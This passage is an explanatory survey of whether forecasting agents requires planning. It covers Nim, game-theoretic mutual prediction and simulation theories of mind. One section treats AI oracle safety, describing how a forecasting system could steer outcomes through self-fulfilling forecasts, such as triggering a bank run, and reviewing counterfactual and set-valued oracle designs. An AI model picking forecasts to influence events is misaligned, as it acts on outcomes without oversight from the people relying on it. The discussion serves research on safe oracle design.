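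The supermarket chain could simplify its problem in the same way. It could go down its list of products and ask the predictor whether a perfect pricing manager who had made the choices so far would put each one on sale. A thousand yes-or-no answers would determine one selection. The argument from the number of possible actions therefore supports the distinction between forecast and advice only if the predictor is asked only about fully specified actions.

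This count includes only the user's work, not the predictor's. If the game is hard, the five answers are hard to produce, and the chess theorem implies that no predictor can produce them quickly for every position on large boards. The predictor, or whoever prepared it, does the planning instead of the user. This supports the limited-computation sense of the search claim, at least for predictors that reliably forecast perfect players.

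The people whose behaviour is recorded do not play perfectly. A plan could also be extracted from a thousand answers given by a predictor trained on real pricing managers, but it would include the managers' blind spots, just as a forecast of a consultant's advice would include the consultant's.

### Nim

Forecasting perfect play in some games, such as Nim, does not require a search through possible moves. In Nim, two players face several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete theory of the game in 1901.

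The XOR of heap sizes 3, 4 and 5 is found by writing each number in binary and adding the columns without carrying. A column with an odd number of 1s gives 1, and any other column gives 0.

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sum is 010, which is 2. The player to move can force a win whenever the sum is not zero, so the forecast is that the first player wins.

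The same sum gives the winning move. Its only 1 is in the twos column, and only the heap of 3 has a 1 in that column. Combining 3 with 2 by the same operation gives 1, so the first player should cut the heap of 3 to 1. This leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, whose sum is zero. Of the first player's 12 possible moves, only this one wins.

The rule works because any move from a zero sum changes exactly one heap, which changes at least one column and makes the sum nonzero. From a nonzero sum, a player can always get back to zero by reducing a heap that has a 1 in the sum's leftmost nonzero column. A player who leaves a zero sum after every turn will eventually leave no counters, having taken the last one.

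A predictor that uses this rule doesn't compare moves, so it doesn't plan. A predictor that searches would have to examine up to 120 positions in this small game and far more with larger heaps, while the sum needs only one more column each time the largest heap doubles. Nim is therefore a logical counterexample to the search claim, as the slips of paper were in the price-cut example. Unlike the slips, Bouton's rule covers infinitely many cases, and it takes very little computation, so it is also a counterexample to the claim about limited computation, at least for this game.

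The method can also be adapted to a change in the rules. Fraenkel describes a variant in which a player may subtract no more than a fixed number on each turn. If the limit is two counters, the predictor first replaces each heap by its remainder on division by 3, so that 3, 4 and 5 become 0, 1 and 2, and then adds as before. The sum is 3, so the first player still wins. But the old winning move, reducing the heap of 3 to 1, now loses, while taking one counter from the heap of 5 wins. A predictor that had only memorised the old move would fail here, but one that knew the theory would succeed without searching. Success in new conditions is therefore not a reliable sign of planning, because a predictor may be using a formula.

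Nim is also a counterexample to the common explanation that chess is hard because it has a vast number of possible moves. Fraenkel (2006) pointed out that Nim games of moderate size have more moves than chess and still have a very easy winning strategy. He also asked whether chess might have an easy strategy that nobody has noticed, and judged this rather unlikely because chess on large boards is EXPTIME-complete. In *Can one perceive the alpine wind of a game?*, the abstract of a talk, Fraenkel describes a long attempt to find the source of the difficulty by adding complications to Nim a few at a time.

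Most games and markets have no known formula like Bouton's. Even in Nim, the formula can't predict every move. The second player, facing heaps of 1, 4 and 5, has ten possible moves, all of which lose against perfect play. The theory gives no reason to expect one over another, so predicting the next move requires knowing something about the player.

### Agents with limited time

If a program reaches a decision in *T* steps, anyone who has the program and its input can find out the decision in about *T* steps by running it. Similarly, a chess champion with two hours for 40 moves has an average of three minutes per move, and an exact copy of the champion, in the same state and facing the same position, could reproduce the move in the same time. This is possible even though perfect chess is hard to compute, because the champion doesn't play perfectly.

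This limits how much computation a forecast needs. If ten rivals each spend a week on their replies, a predictor with copies of all ten never needs to do more than ten weeks of work, though this limit can fail if the rivals are themselves trying to predict the predictor. But running a copy of a planner means running its planning, so the bounded-agent reply shows that the search may be feasible, not that a predictor can do without it.

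Deciding whether a given program will print "match" within *T* steps is also EXPTIME-complete if *T* is written in ordinary digits, and no method can do this for every program much faster than by running the program. Particular programs are often easy to predict, such as the very short one followed by a shop that promises to match any price. The lack of a general shortcut matters for agents whose decisions depend on a lot of computation with no simple pattern in the results.

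The ceiling also applies only if the predictor has the agent's program, and nobody has one for a chess champion or a supermarket chain. A forecaster usually has some past decisions and a rough idea of what the agent wants. Reproducing the agent's reasoning from this information could take more computation than the agent used, because the forecaster has to consider several possible versions of the agent.

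Forecasters can avoid much of this work by giving probabilities. Suppose a chess position has 32 legal moves. A predictor that knows nothing gives each a probability of 1/32, and its loss on the champion's move is log₂ 32, or 5 bits. A modest player might see that only four of the moves are sensible and give each a probability of 1/4. If the champion plays one of the four, the loss is 2 bits. The modest player has then removed three-fifths of the loss without knowing which move is best, though spotting the four may take some looking ahead. Removing the last 2 bits would take something close to the champion's own analysis.

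Whether those 2 bits matter depends on how the forecast is used. The shop in the pricing example only needs to know whether the probability of a match is below 0.6, so even a vague forecast of "between 0.8 and 1" is enough for it to decide.

A predictor can also rely on search done in advance. Chess programmers have used backward induction from positions where the game is over to compute tables that give the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion positions. A program that consults these tables does no planning because it only looks up the results of that earlier search. Training could store the results of search in a neural network in a more compressed form.

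The chess theorem applies to a single program that handles boards of every size. By itself, it doesn't rule out a separate compact program for each size that answers every question quickly but takes an enormous amount of computation to find beforehand. Most complexity theorists would be surprised if such programs existed for chess. But a trained network is a program of this general kind, since it has a fixed size and most of the computation is done in training. So the hardness results limit the total work, including training, and put a much weaker limit on the work needed to answer each question.

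### Forecasts of behaviour in new conditions

The results so far concern how much computation a forecast takes, but a forecaster may also lack information, and more computation can't make up for that. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new environment from a complete record of its behaviour in an old one.

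The assumptions are generous to the observer. The agent has a causal model of the world and always picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, including the utility, but not the model itself. The agent is also *grounded*, meaning its beliefs about the effect of each decision are correct in the old environment.

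In the main example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. The patients then start taking a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at a level that 40 percent of them had before. Bellot and colleagues constructed two causal models, A and B, that fit the old record exactly but make different predictions for the new situation.

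| Share of patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old conditions, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Blood pressure fixed, model A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Blood pressure fixed, model B | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI system with model A would keep choosing treatment 1, and one with model B would switch to treatment 0. Nothing in the record shows which model the system has.

The record narrows the possibilities a little. Among the 40 percent of patients who already had the new blood pressure, treatment 1 worked for everyone and treatment 0 for half. The record doesn't show how the other 60 percent would do at that blood pressure. The system might predict that treatment 0 would work for all of them and treatment 1 for none. Treatment 1 would then succeed in 0.4 of all cases and treatment 0 in 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, a difference of −0.4. If the system predicts the reverse, the shares are 1.0 and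 0.2, a difference of 0.8. The predicted advantage of treatment 1 therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after a change like this. In a case as simple as this one, their condition reduces to a short formula. Let *s* be the share of past patients who already had the new blood pressure, and let *a* and *b* be the success rates of treatments 1 and 0 among them. The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if

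*a* − *b* > (1 − *s*) / *s*.

Here *a* − *b* is 0.5, and the right-hand side is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of past patients had already had the new blood pressure. If half or fewer had, the right-hand side is at least 1, and no record, however long, could be enough.

If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, the record gives no information about which decision the agent will prefer, whatever it contains. Knowing how common each blood pressure level will be in the new population can help, but it isn't always enough. In the example, when the share with high blood pressure rose from 0.4 to 0.9, the observer still couldn't rule out either treatment. Records from several environments narrow the possibilities, as do assumptions about which variables affect which.

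Bellot and colleagues also relaxed their assumptions. If the system's beliefs about the old environment can be off by up to 0.1, by a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the worst case for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the agent is boundedly rational and notices only differences above some threshold, the observer needs a correspondingly larger gap to rule anything out. Less perfect agents are therefore harder to predict by this method, although they may take less computation to copy.

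These results support the step in the argument about oracles that past behaviour is not enough in new situations. They count against the next step, that the only other way to get the answer is to do the planning oneself. Planning wouldn't help here, because a predictor with unlimited time to search would still have to choose between model A and model B, which lead to opposite plans. It needs more information about the agent, such as a look at its internal model. This is one reason Bellot and colleagues think research on world models matters for safety.

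Their results bear mostly on one of the three senses of "requires", the one about training. A network trained on the old record would predict equally well under the old conditions whether it had learned model A, model B or a table of past frequencies, so the training data alone wouldn't favour a network that is right about the new conditions.

However, the theorems are about certainty. An observer can rule out a decision only if every model that fits the record rules it out, including very strange ones. A forecaster who thought model A nine times as plausible as model B could give treatment 1 a probability of 0.9 and might do well over many such cases. The forecaster has to get that judgement of plausibility from something other than the record. People who forecast one another can usually get it by asking what they would do themselves.

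## Agents that predict each other, and forecasts that change what they forecast

Predicting people by imagining oneself in their place is harder when they are doing the same in return. If a shop's rival bases its reply on what it expects the shop to do next, the shop has to predict a prediction about itself. Running a copy of the rival doesn't help, because if two programs each predict the other by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes.

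### Holmes and Moriarty

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated this regress with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes takes a train from London towards Dover, where he can escape by ship. His enemy Moriarty sees him leave and follows in a faster train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury, and Moriarty catches Holmes if they get off at the same station. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work this out and stop there too, so Holmes should stay on to Dover. Moriarty can work that out as well, and so on. Morgenstern thought only an arbitrary decision could end this chain.

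Game theory ends it with an equilibrium. In 1944 Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann gave the chase these payoffs for Moriarty, with Holmes losing whatever Moriarty gains:

| | Moriarty goes to Dover | Moriarty stops at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes goes to Dover | 100 | −50 |
| Holmes gets off at Canterbury | 0 | 100 |

If Holmes goes to Dover with probability *h*, Moriarty's expected payoff is 100*h* from going to Dover and −50*h* + 100(1 − *h*), or 100 − 150*h*, from going to Canterbury. Both equal 40 when *h* is 0.4. By the same method, Holmes does equally well at either station if Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6.

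At these probabilities, neither player gains by thinking one step further. Even if Moriarty learned that Holmes will get off at Canterbury with probability 0.6, his expected payoff could not exceed 40. These numbers come from two short equations, so finding them doesn't require following the chain of guesses.

But this only shows that the two plans fit together once each player expects the other's plan. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that it is unclear why players should learn to play any particular equilibrium. The obvious way to learn one is to play repeatedly and watch each other.

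### Learning to predict an opponent

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which this works. In its model, players repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' possible strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and always chooses what is best given its current beliefs. If the initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, their forecasts eventually become accurate and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

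Beliefs are compatible if they contain a *grain of truth*, which means they give the opponent's actual strategy some probability above zero. If a player gives that strategy one chance in a million, the player's beliefs give any sequence of moves at least a millionth of its probability under the true strategy. On the earlier measure of loss, −log₂ *p*, the player can lose at most about 19.9 bits more over the whole game than somebody who knew the strategy from the start. This limit holds even if the game never ends, so large errors have to become rare.

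Giving every player a grain of truth at once is hard. Each player's strategy is a best response to beliefs about the others, so the set of strategies that players consider possible has to include the best responses to beliefs about that same set. The set can't include every strategy, because there are uncountably many and a player can give positive probability to only countably many.

Some small sets of strategies do work. Wyeth and colleagues describe one that Kalai and Lehrer used for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more in any round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy in the set cooperates until a chosen round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who thinks the opponent will probably start defecting in round 20 may do best to start in round 19, and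 that plan is also in the set.

Matching pennies shows how a natural set of hypotheses about an opponent can leave out what the opponent actually does. Two players each turn up one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, as Moriarty wants to match Holmes's station, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other tosses a biased coin every round, and tries to learn the bias. Unless heads and tails have exactly equal expected payoffs, a player's best response is to play one of them for certain. Each player therefore switches between certain heads and certain tails, which neither player considered possible.

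Nachbar (1997) proved in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that this kind of failure is common. In many infinitely repeated games, if players' beliefs satisfy a diversity condition called neutrality and each player chooses the best strategy given those beliefs, each chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. Nachbar (2003) generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*.

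Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replied that it is enough for players to be able to learn the strategies that are optimal to play, rather than every strategy in a varied set. This weaker requirement can be met in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games such as choosing which side of the road to drive on.

Kalai, Lehrer and Nachbar assumed Bayesian players. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) allows any learning rule based on observed actions, and any degree of patience. Its theorem covers two-player games with opposed interests in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability. Before play starts, a random amount is added to each payoff, and each player learns only their own payoffs. If these amounts are small enough, for almost all payoffs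 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near an equilibrium.

Foster and Young explain the idea with matching pennies played for snacks, such as an ice cream cone or a bag of chips, whose exact value to each player is private. In the simplest case, where players care only about the current round, the argument goes like this:

1. If one player is certain to play heads or tails, an opponent who predicts well will know it and will also choose one side for certain. One of them will then want to switch, so both predictions can't be right.
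2. Good prediction on both sides therefore requires at least one player to randomise.
3. A perfectly rational player randomises only when both options have exactly the same expected value.
4. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, so a given learning rule can produce at most about a million different forecasts. The values of the snacks can be any numbers in a range, so the chance that one of those forecasts makes the options exactly equal is zero.

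Players who care about the future can use more complicated strategies, and most of the proof deals with them. According to the published abstract, predicted probabilities differ substantially from the true ones "a positive fraction of the time".

The theorem counts against the idea that planning is enough for prediction, since these players plan perfectly and still fail. But it depends heavily on step 3. It doesn't cover players who toss a coin whenever two options are nearly equal, because they aren't perfectly rational in this sense.

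Foster and Young's result concerns prediction by the players themselves, and they note that an outside observer may still find regularities. In matching pennies, if each player counts the opponent's past moves and responds to their frequencies, the long-run frequencies of play approach the equilibrium. An observer could forecast those frequencies well by counting, even while the players keep mispredicting each other's next move.

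### Reflective oracles

Wyeth and colleagues used a *reflective oracle* to construct a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. A reflective oracle is a mathematical construction, not an AI system. It answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program prints 'heads' above one half?", and the program may itself query the oracle.

The difficulty is a program that asks the oracle which side it is more likely to print and then prints the other, making any definite answer false. A reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly the one in the question. Here it gives each answer with equal probability, so the program prints each side half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's behaviour. Randomness ends the regress, as it did for Holmes and Moriarty.

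A player with access to the oracle can predict an opponent without running the opponent's program. It asks whether the probability of heads is above one half, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above one quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten questions narrow the range to a width of 1/1,024. The player can avoid planning only because the oracle supplies the answers.

The resulting set contains every computable strategy, along with best responses to every reasonable prior over the set. Kalai and Lehrer's result then applies in a known repeated game. When the players don't know the game either, they can use Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true. Wyeth and colleagues proved that in any computable game, the probability that such a player is within any chosen margin of a best response approaches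 1.

This doesn't contradict Foster and Young. Their theorem is about almost all payoffs in a continuous range, and almost all numbers in such a range are not computable. A result can therefore hold for every computable game without applying to any of the typical cases their theorem describes.

The strategies are also only *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce estimates that eventually converge on the right answer, but nobody can tell from the estimates how close they are. For example, a program can "compute" in this sense whether another program ever stops by running it, answering "no" until it stops, and then changing the answer to "yes". So the construction shows that consistent mutual prediction is possible in principle, but gives no practical way to achieve it. It also assumes that all the players share one oracle. In the game of chicken, that oracle would have to determine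 which of the three equilibria they play.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, applied reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent considers hypotheses about a universe that includes itself, and gives simpler universes more weight. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent treats its own choice as evidence about what other agents will do.

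An agent's belief that its opponent will choose as it does can change the outcome a forecaster should expect. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator earns nothing. If an agent thinks its opponent will make the same choice as it does with probability *s*, it expects 3*s* from cooperating and *s* + 5(1 − *s*) from defecting. Cooperation looks better when *s* is above 5/7 (about 0.71). A standard game theorist would object that the opponent's choice doesn't depend on the agent's, so defecting always earns more. A forecaster who assumed that both players reasoned like the game theorist would wrongly predict defection between two agents of the kind Meulemans and colleagues describe.

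### Forecasts that people hear

A similar loop can arise with only one predictor, if people react to its forecast. Morgenstern and later the philosopher Karl Popper used this to argue that there are limits to what anyone can predict about society. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the reply to this argument back to two 1954 papers, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. Both showed that a public forecast can account for people's reactions and still be right.

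Let *R*(*p*) be the percentage of the vote that a candidate gets after a pollster announces *p*. Vote shares lie between 0 and 100 percent, so *R*(*p*) − *p* is at least zero when *p* = 0 and at most zero when *p* = 100. If *R* is continuous, meaning that small changes in the announcement cause only small changes in the vote, the difference must be zero for some *p*. That forecast is a *self-consistent prediction*, one that is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it. For several linked forecasts, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a prediction exists under the same continuity condition.

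Suppose a candidate would get 54 percent without a poll, but loses a quarter of a point for each point above 50 that the pollster announces, because some supporters stay at home. Announcing 54 would bring the result down to 53. The forecast that stays correct once announced satisfies *p* = 54 − 0.25(*p* − 50), which gives 53.2. The pollster has to know how voters react, but doesn't have to compare actions or pursue a goal.

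If drivers' response to a forecast is not continuous, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once it is announced. Suppose 90 percent of drivers take a road when the forecast says that fewer than 50 percent will, and 10 percent take it otherwise. Every announced forecast is then wrong by at least 40 percentage points. Even if the response is continuous, more than one forecast may be accurate once announced.

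### The bank run

Suppose a forecaster announces what percentage of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money this week. If the forecast is below 50 percent, only the 5 percent who need cash withdraw. If it is 50 percent or more, 95 percent withdraw because they fear the bank will run out of money.

| Announced | Actually withdraw |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 |
| 60 | 95 |
| 95 | 95 |

Both 5 and 95 are self-consistent forecasts. The continuity argument doesn't apply because of the jump at 50, but smoothing out the jump would only add a third self-consistent forecast near 50, and a slight change in the announcement would push withdrawals far from that third forecast.

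Suppose that announcing a 95% chance of a bank run would cause one, and announcing a 5% chance would prevent it. Either forecast would turn out to be right. Knowing more about the bank or its depositors wouldn't help the forecaster choose between them, because both forecasts already take all of that into account.

Something still has to determine which figure the system reports. A program that tries every figure from 0 upwards would stop at 5, and one that works down from 100 would stop at 95. The order determines whether the bank survives, though the programmer may never have thought about it. The system therefore affects the outcome even if it only makes forecasts and has no preference about their effects.

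Choosing by accuracy doesn't solve this, because both forecasts have an expected loss of 0.29 bits per depositor. If a run would involve 99 percent of depositors instead of 95, the expected loss for forecasting a run would be 0.08 bits, and a system that picked the forecast with the best expected score would cause a run by forecasting it.

Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, distinguish such a system from one that just reports its estimated probabilities truthfully. Truthful reporting doesn't determine which of several self-consistent forecasts to give, so the truthful system needs some other way to choose. Training on historical data can't distinguish the two systems, because none of the system's forecasts affected those outcomes. They see some reason to expect truthful reporting, since it takes less calculation, but they don't know of a way to guarantee it.

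The bank run supports the blurring claim better than the price cut did. "How many depositors will withdraw?" is a predictive query, but answering it publicly involves deciding whether there will be a run. The two kinds of query are distinct again if the user specifies the announcement, because "How many will withdraw if the forecaster announces 5?" has only one answer.

### What to announce

Researchers have proposed at least three ways to deal with the choice. The system could answer as if nobody will read the answer, report a set of answers instead of one, or leave the choice to separate code with published rules.

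The table applies them to the bank, assuming that without a forecast, rumours would lead 20 percent of depositors to withdraw, or 60 percent if the rumours were worse, and that depositors who hear several figures react to the highest. Heitzig proposes two kinds of set, which are shown in separate rows.

| Method | Announces, if 20 percent would withdraw | Then withdraw | Announces, if 60 percent would withdraw | Then withdraw |
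|---|---|---|---|---|
| As if unread | 20 | 5 | 60 | 95 |
| Smallest set | 5 or 20 | 5 | 60 or 95 | 95 |
| Set with every self-consistent figure | 5, 20 or 95 | 95 | 5, 60 or 95 | 95 |
| Separate code picks the less harmful figure | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*. Occasionally and at random, the system's answer goes to an automatic judge instead of to people, and the judge rewards the system for accuracy once the outcome is known. People read the other answers, but the system gets no reward for those. Its best policy is therefore to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer, and it gains nothing by influencing readers.

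Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a forecast of 6. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after people read it, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for those people read.

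This method gives up accuracy in the cases where people use the answer. Heitzig objects that it describes a world in which nobody reads the answer, which is the wrong world for anyone reading it. Ignoring a forecast's effects does not make them harmless, as the 60 percent case shows. The method also needs real cases in which nobody reads the answer and a machine can check the outcome. A system asked whether a medical treatment works learns nothing useful unless somebody tries the treatment in those cases.

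Self-consistent forecasts can also return when there are several counterfactual oracles. In an example from Rubi and Johannes, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but accounts for the effect of the other's, so both can arrive at a forecast that is correct only because they both made it.

Heitzig wants to remove the system's choice but keep its influence, since people consult forecasts in order to act on them. The system would report a set of figures, and the outcome would be in that set however a reader narrowed it down, or even if the reader ignored it. Every figure in the set would also be the outcome of at least one of these responses.

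Several sets may qualify, so Heitzig proposes the smallest. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a smallest set exists, even when *R* has jumps. To build it for the bank, the system starts with 20, the percentage who would withdraw if it refused to answer. Announcing 20 would lead 5 percent to withdraw, so it adds 5. Announcing either figure, or both, would lead to a figure already in the set, so the set is complete.

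The smallest set leaves out the possible run because the process starts on the side of 50 where no run occurs. Heitzig's own example, a startup whose chance of success depends on the forecast investors hear, has self-consistent forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. With no forecast, the chance of success is 0.4, and the smallest set contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. The set consists of a continuous range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some isolated points above it.

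The alternative is to require the set to include every self-consistent figure. For the startup, this gives everything from 0.10 to 0.90, which favors none of the three forecasts but doesn't help an investor much. For the bank, mentioning 95 is enough to start the run if depositors react to the highest figure. Both versions give up precision, and the designers still have to choose between them, but they do so before the system sees any question.

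In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide the job between a predictor and separate code, as part of a larger design for AI that predicts without pursuing goals. The predictor answers questions of the form "What will happen if the system publishes *q*?" It treats publication as an *intervention*, an event that somebody brings about from outside, so it doesn't take an announcement of 95 as evidence that the bank was already in trouble.

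Each such question has one answer, so the predictor never has to choose a self-consistent forecast. Ordinary code outside the predictor searches for values of *q* that match the predicted result. If several match, the code chooses among them by explicit, auditable rules, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none match, it can publish the closest value or withhold the answer.

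In the bank case, this code is a version of Karnofsky's loop, with announcements as the actions. Users of the method therefore can't claim that the system as a whole only forecasts, but people can see where the choice happens and argue about the rule. They also have to agree on what counts as harm, which is easy for a bank run but harder for a forecast that helps one candidate and hurts another.

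Both the set method and the separate code rely on predictions about announcements that nobody will make. If the system publishes 5, no one finds out whether publishing 60 would have led 95 percent to withdraw. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. The predictor would still have to generalise from those small cases to a real bank.

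## How people predict other people

People often predict one another's choices, usually without computing an equilibrium or having much record of the other person's past behavior. A leading explanation is that they plan as if they were the other person. If that is right, people predict the way the solving predictor does in the price-cut example.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. The *physical stance* relies on the laws of physics. The *design stance* assumes that a thing will work as its designer intended, which is enough to predict when an alarm clock will ring. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent:

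1. Work out what the agent ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn.
2. Work out what it ought to want, starting with basics such as food, comfort and survival.
3. Work out what it ought to do, given those beliefs and desires.
4. Predict that it will do that.

Step 3 determines what someone should do, as an adviser would, and step 4 predicts that they will do it. The solving predictor did the same when it worked out that the rival should match the price cut and so predicted that it would.

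Even so, the forecast and the best advice differ when the agent is mistaken. Psychologists test children with a story in which Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. The correct forecast is that Sally will look in the basket when she returns, but the best advice is to look in the box. Both answers come from reasoning about how to get the ball, but the forecast uses Sally's beliefs while the advice uses the facts. This counts against the blurring claim, because even a predictor that plans in every forecast must distinguish forecasts from advice.

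Dennett gives the example of Mrs. Gardner, who answers the phone and hears from her husband that he is coming home within the hour with his boss. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. Predicting this from physics alone would require calculating the movements of every car on the way.

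The method is worse at predicting details. Dennett concedes that it can't predict a stock trader's exact purchases or a politician's exact words. He estimates that in a typical chess position it leaves perhaps half a dozen moves with some merit.

Dennett wrote that people use this strategy constantly, and that it was the only known way to attribute beliefs and predict behaviour from them. One objection is that people also predict by habit, role and rule. A passenger expects the bus driver to stop at the next stop because that is the driver's job, and this kind of prediction is closer to the design stance. Even the prediction about Mrs. Gardner's wine needs only the rule that people usually bring what they have agreed to bring.

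The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) has a similar example. Someone who knows that Little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, doesn't need to imagine anything to conclude that he is happy. But such rules have exceptions. If Jimmy's sister had been crying over that dollar, most people would see that he might not be happy, arguably because they put themselves in his place. So people could be using imagination to check the rule even when they seem to rely on the rule alone.

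### Simulation and theory

According to *simulation theory*, people predict others by using their own minds as models. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal argued for this view in separate papers in 1986, and Alvin Goldman did so later. Stich and Nichols (1992), two of the theory's critics, give one of the clearest accounts of it in *Folk Psychology*. In their account, a person's decision-making system normally takes in beliefs and desires, produces a decision, and passes it to the systems that control movement. To predict somebody else, the person disconnects the decision-making system from the systems that control movement, runs it "off-line" on the other person's beliefs and desires, and treats the resulting decision as a forecast of what the other person will decide.

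Stich and Nichols compare simulating another person's decisions to putting a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. According to *theory-theory*, people instead predict each other roughly as an engineer would calculate the plane's behaviour from a textbook. They apply mostly unconscious knowledge about minds, some of it learned and some perhaps innate. For example, they might know that someone who wants something, and believes a certain action will get it, will normally decide to take that action.

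If simulation theory is right, people predict others' choices by planning. Theory-theory may involve planning too. If a rival has ten possible replies to a price cut, knowing that people do what they believe will get them what they want isn't enough to predict the reply. The forecaster still has to work out which one serves the rival best.

Other versions of theory-theory might involve no planning. *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, a later paper by Stich and Nichols, argues that theory-theory in the broad sense doesn't require lawlike generalisations. On that reading, a large store of remembered cases might count as a theory, and someone who relied on it would be a counting predictor. So evidence against simulation doesn't automatically count against the search claim.

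Dennett doubted that simulation was a separate method. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends on what he knows about bridges, and he saw no reason why pretending to be another person should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people, unlike bridges, are very similar to the person imagining them, so one person can run the same process as another without knowing how it works. Heal limited this claim to rational steps of thought. Predicting how a drug will affect somebody's mood, for example, requires knowledge about the drug.

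This defence depends on the forecaster and the target making decisions in similar ways. If they don't, the forecaster would need information about the difference, as an observer did in the blood-pressure example.

### What the errors suggest

Simulation theory predicts egocentric errors, because people will sometimes fail to keep their own beliefs and preferences out of the simulation. People do make such errors, such as the *curse of knowledge*, in which they assume that others know what they know. But theory-theory can also explain this error, if people's theory of minds includes that assumption as a default.

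The two theories differ more clearly about quirks that nearly everyone shares. A simulator's own decision-making has the same quirk, so the forecast should be right even if the simulator has never heard of it. Someone applying a theory of behavior will predict wrongly if that theory omits the quirk.

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were in fact fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest level. Students who heard a description of the experiment predicted that about 1 percent would. Many of those students would presumably have obeyed too, so accurately simulating themselves in the experiment should have led them to predict a higher rate.

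*Against simulation* (2005) uses the errors that adults and children make about other minds as its main evidence against simulation theory. The theory's defenders can reply that the simulation ran on the wrong inputs. This is plausible in Milgram's case, since a student reading a description of the experiment doesn't feel the pressure of an experimenter standing nearby. But they can say the same about almost any error, which makes the theory hard to test unless researchers can check separately what the forecaster imagined.

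### Inverse planning

Forecasters often don't know what the other person wants and have to infer it from what the person has done. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this into a mathematical model. It uses Bayes' rule to infer a goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and every term also depends on the surroundings, such as where the walls are. The model gets P(actions | goal) by planning. It works out how costly each action would be for an agent with that goal, and assumes that the agent usually, though not always, picks a cheap one. To forecast the next action, it averages over the possible goals:

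P(next action | past actions) = Σ P(next action | goal) × P(goal | past actions)

Suppose somebody is walking to either A or B, with equal probability, and a wall with a gap in it stands in the way.

| Goal | Steps going round the wall | Steps through the gap | Probability of going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 13 | 0.62 |
| B | 14 | 12 | 0.27 |

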